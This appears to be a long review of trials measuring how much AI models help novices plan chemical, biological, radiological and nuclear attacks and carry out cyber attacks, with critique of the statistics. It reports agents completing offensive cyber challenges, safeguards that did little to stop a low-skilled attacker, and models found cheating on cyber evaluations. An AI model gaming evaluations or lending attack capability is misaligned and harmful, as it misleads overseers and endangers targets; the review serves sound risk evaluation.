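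Any link between how much participants used the models and whether they succeeded is also hard to interpret, because determined participants may ask more questions and do better for other reasons. Hong and colleagues found no significant link for cell culture, though their data could not rule out a fairly strong one.

No published laboratory trial appears to have tested people with substantial experience, so nobody yet knows whether novices or experts gain more from AI in the laboratory. Active Site hopes to extend its methods to people with other levels of skill, such as PhD students. Righetti thinks researchers should start piloting trials of experts now, but expects them to be substantially harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is harder to define when the research is new, and work that could be misused needs closer oversight. Even the novice trial took four people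 more than a year of dedicated work.

### When someone else does the laboratory work

In all these studies, the novices had to do the physical work themselves. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) is a commentary on the Active Site trial and the trial of novices on computer-based biology tasks. It describes a relatively unexplored case in which a novice uses AI to design an experiment, and trained staff or the machines in a cloud laboratory carry it out. The commentary argues that the laboratory barriers found by Hong and colleagues would largely disappear in this case, and that AI's help with written and computer-based work would become directly useful. It calls for controlled trials that follow the whole process from design to physical result.

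Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* reports that researchers at OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with a robot-run laboratory, had an AI model design real biology experiments and revise them based on the results. The researchers were professionals with a laboratory, so the project does not show how far a novice would get.

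## Chemical, radiological and nuclear planning with fixed skills and budgets

Nearly all the published trials with human participants are about biology. For chemistry, most of the public evidence comes from question sets and experts who grade what models write. Reflection AI, for example, ran a human trial on biological weapons but assessed chemical risk with a multiple-choice test. The models it compared answered between 58.6% and 78.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The company notes that a higher score does not by itself show that a model could help someone develop a weapon.

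The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses harder, open-ended questions, including more than 280 in chemistry. Experts with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 48% on the full set and 38% on the questions about troubleshooting experiments. By late 2025, models were far ahead of PhD holders in biology, and UK AISI described chemistry as "fast catching up". The largest margins it reports, 60% above the experts on general questions and almost 90% on troubleshooting, appear to come from biology, as does its trial of non-experts writing laboratory protocols.

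Critics say nobody has measured how much instruction an amateur needs to carry out even an ordinary, harmless synthesis. Without that measurement, it is hard to judge whether a model's instructions are sufficient. Results from biology may not answer this question. *General purpose models for the chemical sciences* (Alampara, Aneesh and colleagues, 2025) describes "hidden variables" in chemistry, such as seasonal changes in the laboratory, which affect experiments but which chemists seldom control or record. Instructions that look correct to a grader can still fail because of these variables.

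*Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) reports a chemistry study that did involve human participants. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with a US government centre on DualChem, a set of 600 questions whose answers could serve either legitimate research or harm. People with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% without AI and 48% with it, a gain of 16 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. With AI, they scored about the same as the average model alone (50%) and well below the best models (67%).

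Sehwag's announcement does not give the number of participants, how Scale assigned them, or what resources the group without AI could use. If that group worked from memory, some of the gain may come from being able to look things up. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) quotes Sehwag as wanting to know how much uplift a novice can get, but chemistry graduates are novices only under a broad definition, and the largest human study to cover chemistry would have excluded these participants as too skilled.

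### A trial in four domains

In that study, Gupta and colleagues at Amazon and Nemesys Insights asked 527 people to write plans for an imaginary attacker in one of four domains: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear. They invited more than 7,000 people, of whom over 2,000 registered, and staff checked each person's education by hand. Each domain had a maximum level of education and a fixed budget that the plan had to stay within, and all but the nuclear domain also had a minimum level.

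| Domain | Minimum education | Maximum education | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | One college-level course in chemistry or a related subject | Unfinished degree in the field | $7,500 |
| Biological | One college-level course in microbiology, cell biology or a related life science | Unfinished degree in the field | $7,500 |
| Radiological | One college-level course covering radiation | Unfinished degree in physics or a related field, with relevant courses | $7,500 |
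| Nuclear | None | Two courses in nuclear science | $75,000 |

Advanced courses taken at high school counted towards the minimum. Work or hobby experience counted as equivalent to education only for the maximum, so someone who had taught themselves chemistry but never passed a course would apparently not qualify. Gupta and colleagues set no minimum for the nuclear task because it did not involve designing a weapon and they thought introductory nuclear courses would be of little use for it.

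The researchers split the participants in each domain into three groups. The first spent a six-hour day planning with an ordinary search engine. The second spent the same time planning with an AI model, which was given a false name to hide which company had made it. The third planned with the search engine, then had four hours on a second day to revise their plans with the model. The researchers tried to give each group a similar mix of people who had and hadn't used language models before.

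This design measures two kinds of uplift:

- generative uplift = average score of plans written with AI − average score of plans written without it
- revisionist uplift = average score of plans after revision with AI − average score of the same people's plans before revision

The first calculation uses the first-day plans of everyone who worked without AI, so it compares about 45 people with about 90 in most domains. The second compares people with themselves, which removes differences in ability. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so the measured uplift includes any improvement people might have made anyway with four more hours and a second look.

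Participants in every group also received a completed sample plan showing how much detail to include, and facilitators checked that they had filled in every part. Both probably helped people without AI, since a chatbot can also show what a full answer looks like. Measured uplift may therefore be lower than it would be for someone working without this help. The researchers also chose the weapon and target, so the study doesn't measure any effect AI might have on those decisions.

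Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used AI, after facilitators had removed any mention of the model. At least two technical experts and two specialists in terrorism, crime or security marked each plan, and another grader reviewed it if their scores differed too much. The graders scored accuracy and completeness on an 11-point scale and estimated the chance of success from 0 to 100%. They had to judge each stage as if the earlier ones had succeeded. In OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, by contrast, participants who missed a basic step also lost the marks for later ones.

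### When a gain counts as material

Before seeing the results, Gupta and colleagues defined "material uplift" as an improvement from AI on at least one measure that was statistically significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple comparisons and equal to at least 10% of the scale. That means 10 percentage points on an estimate of success, or one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones.

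The correction matters because the study had many measures. If researchers made 20 independent comparisons and AI had no effect on any of them, they would still have a 64% chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level. The study used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of comparisons, so with 20 comparisons each result would have to be significant at the 0.25% level.

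Under such a strict rule, a study can easily find no material uplift even when AI gives a fairly large benefit. Suppose scores on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 and AI raises them by 10. With 45 people using AI, 92 controls and a correction for 20 comparisons, a study would detect the gain in new plans only about 40% of the time, and it would also have to detect a gain in revised plans.

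The requirement for both kinds of uplift also fits poorly with how people use AI. If a model raised the scores of new plans by 15 points but those of revised plans by only 4, the uplift would not count as material under the rule, even though someone who had a chatbot from the beginning would get the full 15 points. Most people with access to AI presumably don't write a whole plan without it first, so the comparison of new plans is more relevant to a decision about release. It is also cleaner, because both groups had the same amount of time.

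The rule is lenient in one respect, because a gain at a single stage is enough to meet it. Suppose a harmless project has two independent stages, with a 5% chance of success at the first and 50% at the second. If AI raises the second to 60%, that stage meets the 10-point requirement, but the chance of finishing the project rises only from 2.5% to 3%. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends asking which bottleneck a model removes or weakens for an actor who already has certain tools.

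### Uplift in one domain of four

Only the radiological domain met the rule for material uplift. The table also gives two results that Gupta and colleagues used to interpret the main result. For the expert-level rating, graders judged whether the model's instruction matched that of an experienced teacher with a PhD. The estimated chance of delivery is the lower of the technical experts' average and the security experts' average, and the researchers compared it with how often known past plots or thefts had reached that stage.

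| Domain | Material uplift | Expert-level instruction, share of plans with AI | Estimated chance of delivery, plans with AI | Historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | No | 69% | 11% | 55% |
| Biological | No | 19% | 7% | 26% |
| Radiological | Yes | 68% | 23% | 7% |
| Nuclear | No | 26% | 8% | 17% |

The quality of instruction reveals little about uplift, as the chemistry results show. Graders rated the instruction as expert-level for 69% of the chemistry plans made with AI, nearly the same share as in the radiological domain, but found no technical uplift in chemistry. They did not give this rating to the plans made without AI. Perhaps people could already find equally good chemistry instructions with a search engine, or perhaps participants received good advice and failed to include it in their plans. We can't tell from the published results which explanation is right.

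Revised chemistry plans improved by the security experts' measures, though the extra four hours could explain some of that gain. New chemistry plans did not improve enough to satisfy the rule. In at least one domain, AI produced significant changes in opposite directions for new and revised plans, so measuring only one type of plan could have been misleading.

The radiological domain had the smallest AI group, with 35 people, so sample size alone does not explain its result. Still, the result is less clear-cut than it looks in the table. Gupta and colleagues describe significant technical gains in new radiological plans, but their discussion does not name a measure on which revised plans also improved enough to meet the rule. They don't know why the model helped more in this domain than in the others, and they made finding out a high priority.

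The technical experts gave new radiological plans an average 28% chance of delivery but revised plans only 17%, although the people who revised had worked four hours longer. This may be because people with a plan of their own tend to patch it instead of replacing it with a better one. The security experts ranked the two kinds of plan the other way round, at 21% for new plans and 28% for revised ones, so the pattern may depend on which part of the plan an expert is judging.

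The historical rates are less useful for comparing domains. The radiological rate of 7% comes from three successes in 42 plots, and it is a much lower threshold than the chemical rate of 55% (214 of 387). If the researchers had used 7% for every domain, the chemical and nuclear plans would have passed too. They also did not restrict the historical cases to people with little training and $7,500. Because this test has no control group, it measures how feasible experts think the plans are and can't show how much AI improved them.

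All these results come from a pre-release version of the model. Amazon then added training data aimed at the problems the study had found and updated the system that moderates the model's output. Gupta and colleagues say that the revised model no longer exceeded their thresholds in follow-up tests, but they give no figures. The size of the drop matters because a result just below a threshold is hard to tell from one just above it. The retest also measured the model only with its new protections working, so it doesn't show what the model could do without them.

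### Leaving out beginners and experts

Gupta and colleagues exclude people with no relevant education because they think such people couldn't turn a model's instructions into action and would face so many other obstacles that the added risk would be minimal. This is plausible for physical work, but it assumes an answer to a question that uplift studies are meant to investigate. A model that explains unfamiliar terms and answers follow-up questions might be most useful to someone who has never taken a course in the subject.

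The participants also only had to write plans, and people without scientific training can get substantial help with written tasks, as the ten non-scientists in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* did. In Gupta and colleagues' own nuclear domain, which had no minimum, participants completed the task.

Physical work is a harder test, and the evidence on it comes from biology. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue from their laboratory experience that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on would-be attackers' lack of tacit knowledge. The Active Site trial partly supports this argument, since many novices learned to grow cells but few completed all the core tasks. No comparable trial exists in chemistry, so nobody can say whether one college course makes much difference to what a person can do in a chemistry lab.

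A better reason to set a minimum is to avoid a floor effect. If plans would get the lowest marks with or without AI, grading them uses money and experts' time but reveals little.

At the other end of the scale, Gupta and colleagues say that including people with medium or high skill would confuse existing ability with help from AI and so inflate the measured effect. For a randomised comparison, this is wrong. Let s be the average score that a group's own skill would earn and g the average gain from AI:

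measured uplift = (s + g) − s = g

Skill raises scores in both groups, so it cancels out. If experts average 70 without AI and 74 with it, the measured uplift is 4, however good they were to begin with. Chance could put more of the best experts in one group, but it is as likely to favour the control group as the AI group. Researchers can reduce this risk by randomising separately at each skill level. The comparison of revised plans is even safer, because it measures each person against their own earlier work.

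Including experts is more likely to lower the measured effect than to raise it if they already score near the maximum. Suppose AI raises novices' scores by 12 points and experts' scores by 2. A study of novices alone would find a gain above the 10-point requirement, but a study with equal numbers of each would find an average gain of 7, and so no material uplift. Where experts gain more than novices, as they seemed to in OpenAI's trial, including them would raise the average, but the increase would reflect real uplift to experts.

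The researchers' argument does apply to their two additional tests, the expert-level rating and the estimated chance of delivery. Experts using AI would probably produce better plans simply because they know more, and neither test has a control group to account for that knowledge. Including experts could therefore push a model over those thresholds even if they had learned nothing from it.

They also justify excluding skilled people by arguing that most safety frameworks are about whether a model newly enables people who could not otherwise pose a credible threat, which rules out experts. That is a good reason to study novices separately, but a weaker reason to assume that everyone above the maximum already knows enough to plan or carry out an attack. The maximum excludes anyone who has finished a chemistry degree, yet the graduates in the DualChem study got only about a third of the questions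 right without AI, and they improved with it. In Anthropic's trials, even biologists with PhDs did not produce a protocol free of critical failures.

So the Amazon study does not cover people whose skills fall between those of its participants and those of specialists, such as chemistry graduates, technicians and people from neighbouring sciences. They may be better able than a first-year student to act on a model's answers. Testing them as a separate group would address a different policy question without affecting the result for novices.

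### What a budget on paper can show

Giving everyone the same budget makes the plans easier to compare. Without a limit, one participant might assume a professional laboratory while another assumed a kitchen, and graders would be comparing the assumptions as much as the plans. A budget also lets graders mark down a plan that costs more than $7,500. If AI helps people choose cheaper methods or avoid unnecessary purchases, the scores can reflect some of that benefit.

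Participants in the study spent no money and did not have to find a seller, wait for a delivery or replace anything they broke. A plan can appear to stay within its budget because its author forgot many of the costs, and a grader may not notice. Money also cannot directly buy hands-on skill.

The cost of mistakes is especially hard to measure. Imagine an amateur with $7,500 for a harmless chemistry project in which each attempt costs $2,500 and has a 20% chance of success. Three attempts give a 49% chance that at least one works. If AI raises the chance of success per attempt to 30%, the overall chance rises to 66%, a gain of 17 percentage points. But if the amateur also spends $2,500 on the wrong equipment because the AI recommended it, there is only enough money for two attempts, and the overall chance is 51%, barely higher than without AI. A grader who gives the written plan one overall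 mark is unlikely to account for this loss.

The estimates of success are uncertain. For biological plans made with AI, technical experts put the average chance of delivery at 7% and security experts at 25%. The two groups drew on different kinds of knowledge, and no one can find out which was closer without carrying out the plans. Gupta and colleagues used the lower figure for their comparison with past plots, which is a reasonable way to avoid overstating feasibility but doesn't make either estimate more accurate.

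If graders overestimate every plan's chance of success by 10 points, the difference between the groups stays the same. But if they estimate every plan's chance at twice its true value, they also double the difference, so a real gain of 5 points looks like 10 and meets the requirement for material uplift. Experts sometimes make large errors of this kind. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the virologists' median forecast for novices without AI was more than four times the actual success rate.

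Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their graders' estimates are projections and that carrying out the plans would be unethical. Researchers can get closer to real conditions with a harmless project, such as an ordinary synthesis for which participants must buy the equipment and do the work within a real budget. This would show how participants handle purchasing, wasted materials and repeated attempts, although the supplies for a harmless project may not be as easy or as hard to obtain as those for a dangerous one.

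The study also cannot show how uplift changes with budget. The nuclear budget was ten times the others, but the nuclear task and the education rules were different too, so the lack of material uplift there is not evidence about the effect of a larger budget. To measure that effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people doing the same task to different budgets, with and without AI, and compare the gain from AI at each budget. They would probably need far more than the 45 or so people per group in this study.

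## Cyber studies of novices, trained users and AI agents

Cyber studies can largely avoid the problem of hypothetical budgets. Researchers can build computer networks for participants to break into legally, so participants can carry out a practice attack instead of just planning one. The equipment is also cheap. A laptop and an internet connection usually provide much of what a novice attacker would use, and far more people have these than own a laboratory.

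In cyber, AI can also do more of the work itself. A biology student who gets good advice from a chatbot still has to grow the cells, but a cyber agent may be able to finish the job alone, in which case its user's skill may matter much less. Two RAND studies published within a month of each other in 2026 differed widely on what novices could do, partly because the first used chatbots and the second used an agent.

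### The RAND trial with chatbots

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the first study of how AI affects non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, Aguirre and colleagues gave 157 people "capture the flag" challenges, in which players break into practice systems to find hidden text. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of linked questions covering an attack from start to finish. Half the participants could use leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The researchers compared novices with "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity.

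AI generally made no statistically significant difference to how many people completed a whole chain. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

The larger gain for novices fits the hypothesis that AI narrows skill gaps, but the trial was too small to test it. If the two tiers were equal in size, each had about 39 people with AI and 39 without. The novices' 18-point gain would then have a margin of error of about 20 points either way, and the 13-point difference between the two tiers' gains would have a margin of about 30. If AI really raised completion from 20% to 38% among novices and from 50% to 55% among technical participants, researchers would need over 400 people in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting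 that novices gained more.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to carry on. This uplift is easy to miss in a study that counts only completed chains. For example, if a chain has three questions and half the controls who reach each question solve it, 12.5% finish. If AI raises success on the first question to 80% but doesn't change success on the other two, 20% finish. The gain is 30 percentage points at the first question but only 7.5 at the end. A trial would need about 36 people per group to detect the first gain and about 375 to detect the second.

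The implications of onboarding uplift for real attacks depend on how much of it was motivation. A committed attacker doesn't need a chatbot's encouragement, so a trial with ordinary volunteers could overstate how much AI would help one. But encouragement could turn curious people into attackers. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new would-be attackers, and that companies prepare for attackers who persist longer.

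Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these results were not statistically significant either. Comparing only those who finish can hide part of the benefit. Suppose the time limit is eight hours, half the participants would need six hours without AI and half would need twelve, and AI doubles everyone's speed. Without AI, only the faster half finish, in six hours. With AI, everyone finishes, half in three hours and half in six, for an average of four and a half. The measured speed-up is then about 1.3 rather than 2.

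The models' safeguards also held people back. Half the AI group had at least one request refused, and 40% of those people, about one in five of the whole group, needed three or more follow-ups. The group might have gained more with a model that never refused.

### The same challenges with an agent

After the trial, RAND tried the same challenges with newer AI. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. It ran on two models from 2026, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The human participants had struggled with the harder challenges for up to eight hours. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

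RAND's researchers conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code can now do attack tasks that had defeated both novices and fairly technical users with the chatbots of 2025. The comparison is evidence of a large change in what the technology can do. It is weaker evidence about novices, because the researchers operated the agent themselves rather than recruiting new participants and randomly assigning some of them to use it. A real novice might fail to install the agent, give it the wrong goal, or not notice that it had stopped working.

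These difficulties could decide who gains most from an agent. Let p₀ be a person's chance of solving a challenge without AI, and let a be the chance that they can get the agent running and use it properly. If the agent always succeeds when someone uses it properly, and a person who can't use it falls back on their own skill, then:

gain from the agent = a × (1 − p₀)

The table uses invented numbers.

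| User | Success without AI | Chance of using the agent properly | Success with the agent | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 60% | 62% | +57 |
| Technical user | 30% | 95% | 97% | +67 |
| Novice with an agent that is easier to install | 5% | 95% | 95% | +90 |

In the first two rows, the technical user gains more because so many novices can't get the agent to work. Once installation is easy, the novice gains far more. Neither result depends on the user learning anything about hacking. Sperisen and colleagues expect the installation barrier to fall quickly, partly because chatbots can help people install the agent.

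RAND changed both the model and the way it was used, so its retest can't separate the two effects. The UK AI Security Institute has some evidence on the effect of how a model is used. In 2025 it improved the instructions and tools given to a model without changing the model itself, and the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved version could also match an earlier success rate of 25% while processing about 13% as much text, so it would have been much cheaper to run.

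Better tools alone were not enough for long attacks. At the end of 2025, models working as agents still struggled on UK AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps. By May 2026, a version of Claude Mythos Preview had completed both ranges. Both results came from agents, so newer models probably account for much of the improvement. To separate the effect of newer models from that of better tools, researchers would have to test old and new models both as chatbots and as agents.

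One reason for caution about the retest is that the agents did not always start from scratch. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model save time and money by building on progress that another model had left on the target. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A solved challenge may therefore not always mean that an agent carried out the whole intended attack, although a shortcut would serve a real attacker just as well.

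### Money in place of skill

A novice using an AI agent may be able to make up for some missing skill by paying for more computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Each doubling of the computing power a model used during an attempt added roughly the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. A study that gives every agent a small computing budget could therefore understate what a user able to pay for more would achieve.

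Attempting these attacks with AI costs little compared with a laboratory. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a long attempt on the corporate network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and about $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost just over $1 but did not get as far. The attack would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours.

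The same tests give some indication of how long a developer's safeguards can keep such abilities from novices. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier and was one of the models in RAND's retest. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 matched only the older Opus 4.5. Refusals hardly affected the tests of open-weight models. But running an open-weight model can be harder than signing up for a commercial service, so novices may need someone else to package it for them.

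### A competition where stronger teams gained speed

Data from a hacking competition seem to show that AI helps experienced users more. Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, ran a three-day contest with 36 challenges in November 2025. The company's *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025* compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 human-only teams. Hack The Box's main message is that AI helps skilled teams most and that employers should train their staff to direct it.

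Among higher-ranked teams, the AI teams had a smaller advantage in solving challenges but a larger advantage in speed.

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate, as a multiple of human-only teams' | AI teams' speed, as a multiple of human-only teams' |
|---|---|---|
| All active teams | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| Top 25% | 2.84 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Top 10% | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Top 5% | 1.69 | 4.1 |

AI teams near the bottom of the rankings were 12.5% slower than comparable human-only teams, according to IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). Their agents often got stuck in unproductive loops, which Hack The Box linked to weak supervision and limited skill with the tools.

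Teams chose their own tools, so these numbers don't measure uplift as a randomised trial would. Teams that entered with an agent may have been better or keener than the rest. Among teams that attempted at least one challenge, 73% of the AI teams and 46% of the human-only teams solved one. Some of that gap could come from casual human-only entrants who tried one challenge and gave up.

The rankings are a bigger problem for the claim about experience. Hack The Box ranked teams by their competition results, which AI had already improved for some of them. A beginner whose agent solved 30 challenges would count as "elite", while an experienced professional who performed poorly that weekend would not. The top 5% may also be a tiny sample, because it contained only six AI teams if the company ranked them only against each other.

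The choice of average also makes the overall advantage look large. Hack The Box got the figure of 3.2 by calculating the ratio of AI teams' solve rate to human-only teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios so that popular challenges would not dominate. This gives a lot of weight to challenges that few teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 4% and 0.5% solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, which average 5, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges overall. Hack The Box reports that, among teams that had solved at least one challenge, the solve rate was 27% with AI and 16% without, a ratio of 1.7.

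The two datasets are more consistent on success rates than the company's message suggests. In both, the less successful or less skilled group had the larger advantage from AI. The datasets differ on speed. RAND's novices gained more speed than its technical participants, while in the competition the top teams gained the most.

Several factors could explain this. RAND's participants asked chatbots for advice and had to act on it themselves, while the competition teams supervised agents that could act on their own. An expert can quickly tell when an agent is wasting time and redirect it. RAND's technical participants were also probably far less skilled than the best competition teams, so the two studies may have measured the same relationship between skill and uplift at different skill levels. Both studies also measured speed only among people or teams that succeeded, which can distort the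 comparison in either direction.

### What the user still contributes

The competition suggests that in late 2025 expert humans could still do things that agents could not. The best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, the best AI team solved 32, and there were three challenges that no AI team solved. The AI teams' advantage was greatest on medium-difficulty challenges, where their solve rate was 3.89 times that of human-only teams, and fell to 2.97 times on hard ones.

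Another comparison of humans and agents, reported by the cybersecurity news site SC Media, found that agents worked cheaply and well when they had a clear target and enough guidance. Otherwise, they tended to repeat methods that had already failed. In one case, an agent took about 500 actions over an hour without finding a weakness that a human analyst found and used in about five minutes. The researchers judged that the best approach was for humans to direct the work and AI to carry it out. If that still holds, an expert would get more from an agent than a novice would, at least on targets where the way in is not obvious.

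In a case study, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) followed a student with no hacking experience who used an agent framework over almost a year. They compared her results with those of 29 people who had attempted the same national competition challenges. They concluded that the agent made it easier to get started by providing an overview, structure and guidance, which resembles RAND's onboarding uplift.

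The study can't show how large the effect was. The student was also one of the two researchers, who ran no significance tests because they had only one case. She had about six years of experience operating computer systems, so another study might not have called her a novice. Many of the 29 people in the comparison group also used AI, so the study compares kinds of AI use as much as it compares AI with no AI.

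Some users seem to check very little of what their agents produce. Carnegie Mellon CyLab's *Skill or Shortcut?* describes entrants in the 2026 edition of a Carnegie Mellon competition who used agents on the challenges and submitted large numbers of wrong answers, faster than a person could type them. Some were disqualified. A user who can't recognise a right answer can still win a contest this way if wrong answers aren't penalised. Outside a contest, each failed attempt gives someone a chance to notice the attack.

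### Targets that do not fight back

No one defended the practice systems in RAND's studies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says its ranges also lack active defenders, as well as defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. An attacker on such a system has no need to avoid detection. Designers also build a solution into every challenge of this kind, whereas a real attacker may spend days on a target with no usable weakness.

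Passive targets, which have no active defenders, make success rates too high for everyone, but their effect on measured uplift depends on which attackers real defenders would catch. In an invented example, 10% of people working by hand and 90% of those with an agent succeed against a passive target.

| Target | Without AI | With an agent | Difference in percentage points | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
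| Nobody defending | 10% | 90% | +80 | 9 |
| Defenders stop half of all successful attacks | 5% | 45% | +40 | 9 |
| Defenders stop half of those done by hand and 90% of those by agents | 5% | 9% | +4 | 1.8 |

An obstacle that affects both groups equally leaves the risk ratio unchanged, as with access to a laboratory. If agents are easier to catch, both measures fall, and a study with passive targets could greatly overstate uplift.

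Agents may be easier to catch. *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools* (Sabin, 2026) quotes Google's chief threat analyst as warning that autonomous attacks produce a lot of suspicious activity. But defenders must also react in time. The FBI reported that some attacks with a free agent framework went from first targeting an organisation to gaining privileged access in under three hours. An attacker who wants to steal valuable data and leave may not care about being noticed the next morning. Tests on passive targets therefore probably overstate uplift more for attackers who need to stay hidden for months than for those who don't.

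Attack-only tests leave out defenders, who can use AI too. ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen Report Finds AI Model Can Run Full Intrusion Unaided* covers tests in which countermeasures designed to stop AI attackers cut their success by more than 95%. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, sells such products, and few organisations are likely to have all the countermeasures in place. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set agents to attack and defend at the same time, and found that which side did better depended on how success was defined. For example, a defence that closes a hole by breaking the service it was meant to protect may not count as a success.

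Even a large cut in the success rate may not stop an attack that is cheap to repeat. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, describes a hacker whose agents tried to break into over 1,200 websites from late September 2026 and breached about 100 companies, a success rate of roughly 8%. That is far below the 100% in RAND's retest, but the AI cost only about $5,000, or $50 per breach. If better defences had prevented 95% of the breaches, the hacker would still have got into about five companies at $1,000 each. A study in which each participant gets one attempt at one target doesn't measure the effect of attacking many targets, so it could understate the harm an agent makes possible even while it overstates the chance of success against any one target.

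Sperisen and colleagues think future tests will need active defenders, and warn that these tests will be more complex and expensive. The results will also depend on how good the defenders are, so researchers would have to report the starting resources of both attackers and defenders.

### Novices with agents in real attacks

The clearest real case of a novice using agents became public in June 2026. The security research group OALABS recovered records of more than 1,000 agent sessions from a server that an attacker had used. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* reports that the attacker often gave Claude only vague instructions and left it to work out the rest. The agents' safeguards did little to prevent this.

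Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, notes that the attacker's own logs still gave away their identity and location. The agents could supply the skill to break in, but the attacker either did not know enough to ask for help staying hidden or did not think of it. A capture-the-flag challenge would have scored these attacks as complete successes, even though the attacker was exposed.

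This case shows that a person who gives an agent unskilled instructions can breach real companies, which no trial has tested. It does not show how often such people succeed, because nobody knows how many others tried and failed. The researchers also inferred the attacker's skill largely from the prompts, but an experienced hacker may write vague prompts too if the agent doesn't need better ones. Nobody can know what this person would have managed with the ready-made attack software that unskilled hackers used before AI.

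Reports from later in 2026 describe the tools in more detail than the people using them. The free frameworks that Sabin describes need only a target and an objective. Their agents then plan the attack, share what they find and change tactics when something fails, so there is less need for the human direction that earlier agents lacked. But the known users include organised groups, one of which targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and the reports don't establish that the other users were novices. Forlini likewise doesn't say how skilled the hacker with 1,200 targets was.

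Novices may also find it harder to repeat RAND's retest with the same kind of product today. Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* reports that by late October 2026, every leading US developer the company tested had restricted autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special authorisation. Some of the restricted models could still help find software weaknesses. Anyone who can run an open-weight model, or use a framework that someone else has built around one, can avoid these restrictions.

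A new randomised trial could show how much of the agents' ability novices can use. RAND's trial remains the main one of its kind, and UK AISI's list of publications up to 26 October 2026 includes no newer cyber trial with human participants. RAND's participants used chatbots that are now more than a year old, so the trial's small and uncertain estimates of uplift are a poor guide to what a similar group could do with a current agent.

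## From study participants to real actors with fewer or more resources

Nobody runs trials on attackers, so every estimate of how much AI would help them starts from results for other people. These results apply to attackers who face the same obstacles as the participants, use AI in the same way, and have similar motivation, time and help. Few attackers would match the participants on all of these, but some of the differences don't matter.

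### When a result carries over

According to *Towards Improving the External Validity of Software Engineering Experiments with Transportability Methods* (2026), a trait makes a trial's results harder to apply to another population if it changes how much people gain from AI and also affects who enters the trial. Researchers can correct for such a trait by weighting each subgroup's gain by its share of the new population, as they would for a different mix of skill levels.

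Suppose AI raises success by 15 percentage points among people who use chatbots every day and by 3 points among everyone else. The average gain would be 12.6 points in a trial where 80% of participants are daily users, but 5.4 points in a population where only 20% are. If both groups gained equally, the share of daily users wouldn't affect the average.

The correction needs participants of every relevant kind and data on attackers' traits, but such data hardly exist. Romero-Severson and colleagues think a truly representative sample is probably impossible, and recommend recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. Some samples lean towards skilled people for practical reasons. McCaslin and colleagues warn that AI companies' employees may be more technically sophisticated than many attackers, and that people with security clearances may know more about the subject.

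How long people keep trying may matter as much as their skill. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), biosecurity experts and superforecasters estimated how likely science graduates would be to make a known virus in a working laboratory without new AI help. The median estimate was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six months and 7% after a year. Righetti combined these figures with estimates of how long people would persist, and calculated that 63% of the expected successes would come from people who kept going for at least a year. If the forecasters are right, an eight-week trial covers a period in which few novices would succeed without new AI help. It could miss AI's effect on the most persistent people, though it would be a better guide to those who give up early.

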